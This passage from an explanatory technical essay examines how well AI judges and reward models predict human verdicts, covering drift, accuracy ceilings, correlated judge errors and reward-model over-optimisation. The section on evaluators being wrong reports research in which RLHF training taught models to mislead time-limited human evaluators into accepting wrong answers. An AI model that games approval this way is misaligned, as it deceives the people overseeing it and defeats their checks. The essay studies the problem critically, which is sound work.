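The model itself may also cause the standard to drift, unlike in the cases so far. People who judge its answers every day may get used to them and judge later answers differently. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call this *performative prediction*, where using a model changes the distribution it is supposed to predict.

Suppose evaluators who are used to answers of L words come to prefer answers of 100 + 0.5L words on average. A company's first model writes 100 words, so its evaluators prefer 150. The company trains a predictor of the preferred length and makes the next model write 150 words. Evaluators get used to that and prefer 175. Further rounds of retraining raise the preferred length to 187.5 words, then 193.75, and so on towards 200. At 200 words, evaluators prefer the length they already get, so retraining no longer changes it.

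Perdomo and colleagues call this a stable point, meaning that the model is the best predictor of the data that its own use produces. They prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if people respond weakly enough to the model and the loss function has a suitable shape. In this example, with squared error, the preferred length must change by less than one word for each word the model adds. If it rose by 1.2 words, answers would go from 100 words to 220, 364 and 537, and keep growing.

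A stable point isn't necessarily the one with the lowest error. Suppose evaluators disagree more about long answers, so that the variance of their preferred lengths is 10L. If the model both predicts and writes L words, its expected squared error is

$$(100-0.5L)^2 + 10L$$

The mean squared error is 2,000 at the stable point of 200 words but 1,900 at 180 words. At 180, evaluators prefer 190 words on average, so the prediction is off by 10 words, but the evaluators disagree less with each other. Perdomo and colleagues call the model with the lowest error performatively optimal. Ordinary retraining doesn't find it, because each round treats the evaluators' current preferences as fixed. Perdomo and colleagues also prove that, under similar conditions, the stable and optimal points are close together when people respond only weakly to the model.

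A developer shouldn't necessarily want the optimal model, either. Its error is lower partly because it makes people easier to predict, and the evaluators in the example would have preferred longer answers.

The bounds with a fixed Δ don't cover this situation because they assume that the sequence of standards doesn't depend on the labels the learner receives. Here, the labels determine the model, and the model influences the next standard. The amount of drift also depends on the company's decisions. In the stable case, the answers grow by 50, 25 and then 12.5 words, so the drift shrinks towards zero and a fixed Δ is too pessimistic. In the unstable case, they grow by 120, 144 and then 173 words, so the change eventually exceeds any fixed limit.

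Retraining more often on newer labels, the usual remedy for drift, reduces the lag when the drift has an outside cause. It can backfire when the model itself causes the drift, because each retraining can move the standard again. In the unstable case, faster retraining only makes the answers grow sooner.

A company could estimate how much of the drift its model causes by randomly assigning some evaluators to work that doesn't include the model's answers, and occasionally giving both groups the same saved items to judge. Drift in the unexposed group must have another cause, such as the other AI products that people use. The difference in drift between the groups estimates the model's effect. This effect may be small for any one company because its evaluators also see other companies' models, even if all the models together are changing what people expect.

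## What follows for systems trained or judged on predicted human verdicts?

When developers use predicted verdicts to compare systems, they average over many predictions, so random errors mostly cancel out. Training on predicted verdicts pushes a system toward answers with high predicted approval, which can make it favor answers on which the prediction is wrong.

### How close are current predictors to their ceilings?

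Most preference datasets hold one vote per comparison, so nobody can calculate the highest accuracy a model could reach on them. *DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the most recent accuracies on human votes, for two reward models tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons in which the voter had picked a winner. One model is public, and the other is a private model that LM Arena, which runs the site, trained on over five million human comparisons.

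| Type of prompt | Comparisons | Private model | Public model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% | 57.3% |
| Mathematics | 120 | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| Other expert subjects | 200 | 71.5% | 65.5% |
| Everyday requests | 376 | 74.2% | 59.6% |

The private model's figures have standard errors of two to three points. The best achievable accuracy is at least roughly as high as its score, so about 17 points of the public model's error on coding were avoidable. The other 26 points could be mostly unavoidable or mostly avoidable. Scores may be highest on mathematics because voters can agree that an answer is wrong.

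In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people chose the more persuasive of two arguments. Two people agreed on 56.0% of pairs, and an AI judge matched the majority on 72.0%. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first measures agreement with another person and the second measures agreement with the majority. As with the designers' votes, the ceiling for matching individual votes is the majority's average share, which was 65.2% here. If the judge's misses fell equally on close and lopsided pairs, it matched about 0.72 × 0.652 + 0.28 × 0.348 = 57% of individual votes. That is about as well as one person predicts another, and 8 points below the ceiling.

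Researchers still treat agreement between humans as the ceiling for model judges, which makes the judges look better than they are. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.591 between GPT-5.5 and the majority of human votes on design recommendations. The experts had a kappa of 0.724 with each other, so the paper puts GPT-5.5 at 82% of the human ceiling. By the earlier formula, if chance agreement is about 50%, the ceiling for predicting even one expert could be as high as √0.724 = 0.85, and GPT-5.5 would then be at 69% of it.

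The error floor is sometimes practically zero. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 generated responses, and their ratings had an average correlation of 0.967. Nearly all of a judge's disagreement with those raters would be excess error.

Published estimates of label noise are a poor substitute for repeated votes. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the noise in Anthropic's preference data at 39%. That is too high to be the error floor, because it would limit any model to predicting 61% of the verdicts, and Siththaranjan and colleagues' reward model predicted 72.6% of the helpfulness verdicts.

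### Benchmarks with verified answers

Human disagreement does not limit how high a judge can score on a benchmark with checkable answers. A perfect judge would score 100% unless the answer key contained mistakes. Much of RewardBench v2 has checkable answers, including its sections on mathematics, factual accuracy and following precise instructions.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 the same 400 pairs from RewardBench v2. The models averaged 92% on these pairs and 71% on 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset labelled by people and language models.

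The 92% figure mostly measures whether the judges can recognise a better answer, and is weak evidence of how well they predict people. The 71% figure is also hard to interpret. The estimated noise in PKU-SafeRLHF is only 1.4%, which would put the maximum achievable accuracy near 99%. But the judges may be applying a different standard from the original annotators, and without repeated votes we can't tell how much of the 29% error is irreducible.

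### Comparing whole systems

Suppose system A beats system B in 55% of comparisons, and an AI judge gets a random 25% of them wrong. A's observed win rate is

$$0.75 \times 0.55 + 0.25 \times 0.45 = 0.525$$

The judge halves A's lead but leaves A ahead. With true labels, a 5-point lead equals two standard errors after about 400 comparisons. With the judge's labels, it takes about 1,600 because of the 1/(1 − 2ρ)² factor from the section on training labels. Since the judge's labels are cheap, the company can buy more.

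These numbers are a minimum, because a true lead of exactly two standard errors would be measured as smaller than that half the time. Lee (2026) estimates in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* that a 90% chance of detecting a lead takes about 2.63/δ² judgements, where δ is the distance of the win rate from one half. A win rate of 55% therefore takes 1,052 judgements, and 52.5% takes 4,208. Lee also proves that when a system's advantage is spread thinly over many kinds of prompt, no choice of prompts reduces the number much.

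Now suppose the judge still gets 25% of comparisons wrong, but B writes longer answers and the judge is biased towards longer answers. It wrongly picks B in 20% of comparisons and A in 5%, so A's observed win rate is 55 − 20 + 5 = 40%. After 1,600 comparisons, that is eight standard errors below 50%. The company would choose the wrong system, and more comparisons would only increase its confidence in that choice.

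*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) measured how much verdicts change when the human evaluators change. Two crowdworkers and two experts had judged each of 10,461 comparisons between six models. On the 2,885 comparisons where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts, the crowdworkers and the experts chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. The six models still ranked in the same order under both sets of labels, because most of these reversals cancelled out.

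The differences between expert and crowdworker verdicts didn't cancel out completely. Switching from experts to crowdworkers shifted the models' win rates by different amounts, with a standard deviation of about 1.9 points. Part of that is chance, since each model appeared in only about 3,500 comparisons. Two of the six models were 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance of swapping places. Jha estimates that the same shifts would change the order of a ten-model leaderboard 86% of the time, assuming evenly spaced models and independent shifts.

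An AI judge's verdicts can also shift with the output format. Jha asked one judge for the same verdicts as a structured record and as a bare number, and the two verdicts matched on only 47.2% of 500 items. When the judge's preference reversed, it moved from the first answer to the second 146 times and from the second to the first 3 times. A company that changed the format between two evaluations could mistake this shift for a change in the systems it was evaluating.

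### Does adding more judges help?

A panel of AI judges removes only the errors its members don't share. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families label 1,000 pairs of sentences. The majority verdict of 100 people served as the correct label. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of pairs, and its best member on 71.8%. Kohli estimates that nine judges with the same individual error rates but independent errors would have reached about 94%.

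The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. By the earlier formula for groups of stressed evaluators, nine such judges are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2 independent ones, and adding more judges could not raise that figure above about 2.6.

Models from different companies can make the same mistakes. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.56 between GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on RewardBench, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. In *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), a GPT-5 judge tracked the average opinion of 36 people about as well as two people's combined ratings would. Adding more people helped a lot, while averaging several AI judges helped only a little. In Ai and colleagues' study of advertisements, a vote among the eight leading judges was less accurate than a small model trained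 on human judgements.

Correlated errors can make judges seem to share more faults than they do. Two models that predicted human verdicts as well as possible would make the same guess on every item, so both would be wrong whenever a human evaluator gave a different verdict. Their errors would have a correlation of 1, even though neither model had a systematic fault.

Mistakes in an answer key have the same effect. Suppose 4% of the RewardBench labels were wrong, and each judge independently misjudged 4% of the pairs. Each judge would score 92%, as the three leading judges did, and the correlation between their errors would be 0.46, which is within Hossain and colleagues' 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.68. They found that flipping some labels barely changes the correlation, but they tested this on ten weaker judges with an average accuracy of 63%, whose own mistakes far outnumber the flipped labels.

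Kohli's data contain better evidence of a shared fault. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. People may have split almost evenly on some of these, in which case a "wrong" answer only matched the slightly smaller half. But in about half of the shared mistakes, the judges answered "contradiction", which was the correct label for only 16.5% of items. Chance splits among the human annotators do not easily explain such a strong bias towards one label.

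### How many human labels can a judge replace?

If a model judge has a systematic error, a company can measure the error on a small set of human labels and subtract it. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves a limit on how many human labels this correction can save.

Scoring models against a fallible judge's answers can rank them in the wrong order, so some correction is necessary. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly. Model A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, and model B gets the same 80 right and 10 more. Measured against the judge's answers, A scores 95 and B scores 90. B is more accurate but scores lower because each question that a model gets right and the judge gets wrong counts against the model.

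In the general setting, each answer has a true score s, which is 1 if the answer is good and 0 if it isn't, and a judge's score s̃. The company has both scores for n answers and only the judge's for another N, where N is much larger. A method called prediction-powered inference estimates the model's true average as

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde s_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(s_j-\tilde s_j\big)$$

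The first term is the judge's average on the large set, and the second corrects it by the judge's average error on the small set. The estimate is right on average however biased the judge is. A refined version gives the judge less weight when its scores are less informative. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method that uses only the scores, and not the content of the questions, has a lower variance.

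Even with unlimited judge scores, the refined version makes each true label worth at most 1/(1 − r²) labels, where r is the correlation between the true scores s and the judge's scores s̃. If the judge agrees with the true scores at least half the time, but no more often than the model gives good answers, r² is at most one half, so each true label is worth at most two.

An example shows where the factor of two comes from. Suppose the new model gives 900 good answers and 100 bad ones, and the judge also gets 90% of the answers right, making 100 mistakes. In the best case, it flags all 100 bad answers and 100 good ones. Half the flagged answers are then bad, but the company still needs true labels to find that out. Without the judge, the variance of a score is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. With it, only the flagged fifth is uncertain, and the variance is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. Each true label is therefore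 worth 1.8 labels collected without the judge. If the judge instead missed 50 bad answers and flagged 50 good ones, each label would be worth only 1.25.

As both accuracies approach 100%, the best case approaches two. The judge has to be much more accurate than the model to do better than that. For example, Dorner and colleagues show that the best case rises to ten if the judge makes a fifth as many mistakes as the model.

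The savings were smaller in practice. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and on MT-Bench, the savings factor stayed below two except when the strongest judges of 2024 marked a much weaker model, Llama 2 7B. The theorem still applies to newer judges, because it depends on how the judge compares with the model under test, and companies most want to evaluate the newest models. A judge can be much more accurate than the model if checking an answer is easier than producing it.

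When the true score is one evaluator's preference, disagreement between evaluators also limits how many human labels a judge can save. Suppose two systems are evenly matched and a judge reaches the 80% ceiling of the three-group example. Its correlation with the evaluators' verdicts is 0.6, so each human label combined with the judge is worth at most 1/(1 − 0.36) ≈ 1.6 labels used without it. If the judge reported the exact label probability η(x) instead of a single label, the limit would be 1/(1 − κ), where κ is the evaluators' kappa with each other. In the example κ is 0.48, which gives a limit of about 1.9 even for a judge with perfect knowledge of the pool.

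### Training against a predictor

Comparisons use whatever answers the systems happen to give. Training changes the answers, and it can turn a rare mistake into a common one.

Suppose 1% of a language model's answers contain a confident false claim, and a reward model scores these answers above all others. Only about 2% of random pairs contain exactly one such answer, so the flaw lowers the reward model's accuracy on a test of random pairs by at most 2 points. But if a developer generates 100 answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward, the kept answer contains a false claim whenever any of the 100 does, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

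Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) studied this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a large reward model in place of human evaluators. They trained a smaller reward model on the large model's verdicts, then either selected answers that the smaller model scored highly or trained a model to produce them. Scores from the smaller model kept rising, while scores from the larger one rose at first and then fell, a pattern called over-optimisation.

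Label noise can change many of a reward model's preferences while barely lowering its test accuracy. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), researchers swapped some of the labels in Anthropic's data before training reward models on it. Swapping 10% lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points but reversed the model's preference on 11% of pairs, though some of those reversals might also occur between two training runs on the same clean labels. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) also reports a small drop on RewardBench, from 84.3% to 80.4%, after 25% of the labels were randomly corrupted. Two reward models with almost the same accuracy can therefore rank many answers differently, and training would push a language model towards the answers its own reward model overrates.

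Even a reward model that has learned nothing can push training in a particular direction. In *Aligning to Illusions*, a reward model trained on pure noise ranked answers by length. A language model trained against it would presumably change only the length of its answers.

### Correcting the reward model during training

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) treats over-optimisation as a distribution shift. The human comparisons are of answers that the language model gave before training. As training changes the language model, the reward model has to score answers unlike those it learned from. If the reward model can't represent human preferences exactly, it fits them best for the kinds of answers most common in its data, which are not the kinds the language model now gives. Even unlimited comparisons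 of the old answers wouldn't solve this.

Their solution is to retrain the reward model on the same comparisons with different weights. The weight of a pair of answers a and b to prompt p is

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(a\mid p)\,\pi_{\text{now}}(b\mid p)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(a\mid p)\,\pi_{\text{start}}(b\mid p)}$$

where π is the probability that the language model produces the answer, now or at the start of training. If each answer has become twice as likely, the pair counts four times. If each has become half as likely, it counts a quarter. The reward model then fits best on the old answers that most resemble the new ones. Retraining after every update would take too much computing, so Ackermann and colleagues do it in stages. On a summarisation task and a chatbot task, the final language models were better than those from standard methods.

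The correction needs no new human labels, but its main weakness is that it can only reweight the old comparisons. If none of them includes a particular kind of false claim, no set of weights can teach the reward model to penalise it. The weights also become extreme as the language model moves away from its starting point, so a few comparisons dominate the reward model's training. In Ackermann and colleagues' error bound, offsetting a tenfold increase in the largest weight takes roughly 100 times as many comparisons. Developers can reduce both problems by limiting how far the language model moves, but this also limits what it can learn.

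New comparisons of the current model's answers would be better, if the developer can afford them. They would correct the reward model in the example if people notice the false claims.

### When the evaluators are wrong too

If people also prefer the confident false claim, new comparisons will agree with the reward model and won't reveal its mistake. In the February item, training a language model against a reward model that predicts "29" makes it give the wrong number of days, and both predicted and actual approval go up.

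*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) tested how training a model on human feedback affects people's ability to judge its answers. People had limited time to judge its answers to questions about long texts and its solutions to programming problems. After training, the model convinced them more often but wasn't correct more often. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading task and 18 on the programming task.

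Nobody had told the model to mislead anyone. Training rewarded answers that evaluators accepted, and a wrong answer that looks right gets the same reward as a correct one. The time limit probably made the effect larger, and the models tested are now old. But the people who supply preference data also work quickly, and newer models produce longer, more technical work that is harder to check.

As with shared misconceptions, testing the reward model against new human verdicts wouldn't reveal the problem. The developer would need an independent way to check whether the answers are correct, such as running the code.

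### Is predicted approval good enough?

Human verdicts may themselves be wrong, and this is a much stronger objection to using predicted approval to oversee AI systems than the objection that even a perfect predictor may miss a fifth of those verdicts. A 20% error floor that comes from differences in taste mostly means that more labels are needed. A false belief that every evaluator shares does not raise the error floor, but training can spread it through most of a model's answers, so a low floor is not evidence that predicted approval is safe to optimise.

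Developers can try to reduce errors by averaging many verdicts, asking better questions and checking facts directly. Averaging works for random error in comparisons of whole systems, as in the example with a 55% win rate, but it doesn't help much when each verdict leads to its own decision. If an AI judge with 92% accuracy decides which of 10,000 actions an AI agent may take, it will make about 800 wrong decisions, even if it ranks agents perfectly.

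Judging answers against written criteria can remove much of the disagreement. In *Personalized RewardBench*, an AI judge and human annotators who applied the same written criteria to each user's case preferred the same answer in 97.5% of 2,830 pairs. But these pairs were easy to judge, with people scoring one answer 0.97 out of 1 on average and the other 0.12. The difficulty also shifts to whoever writes the criteria, because they have to know what the user wants.

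Checks against facts are the strongest part of the reply because they don't depend on what evaluators believe. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) examines AI judges that decide whether a source supports a claim, using 1,248 human-reviewed decisions. It concludes that a developer can calibrate a judge for this task without paying for the most expensive model. But no single model was reliably right on the cases where judges disagreed, and the paper recommends leaving those to people.

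Predicted approval is probably adequate for choosing between writing styles, where approval is the goal, and for comparing systems when a sample of human labels can reveal the judge's bias. It is much less reliable when approval stands in for something evaluators can't see, such as whether a long proof is valid, and less reliable still after a system has been trained to maximise it.

Developers can find out which case they are in by checking answers chosen for their high reward. In the example with false claims, 100 random pairs of old answers would include about two that reveal the flaw. Among 100 high-reward answers, about 63 would contain a false claim, so an expert with enough time to check each answer would find the problem after only a few.
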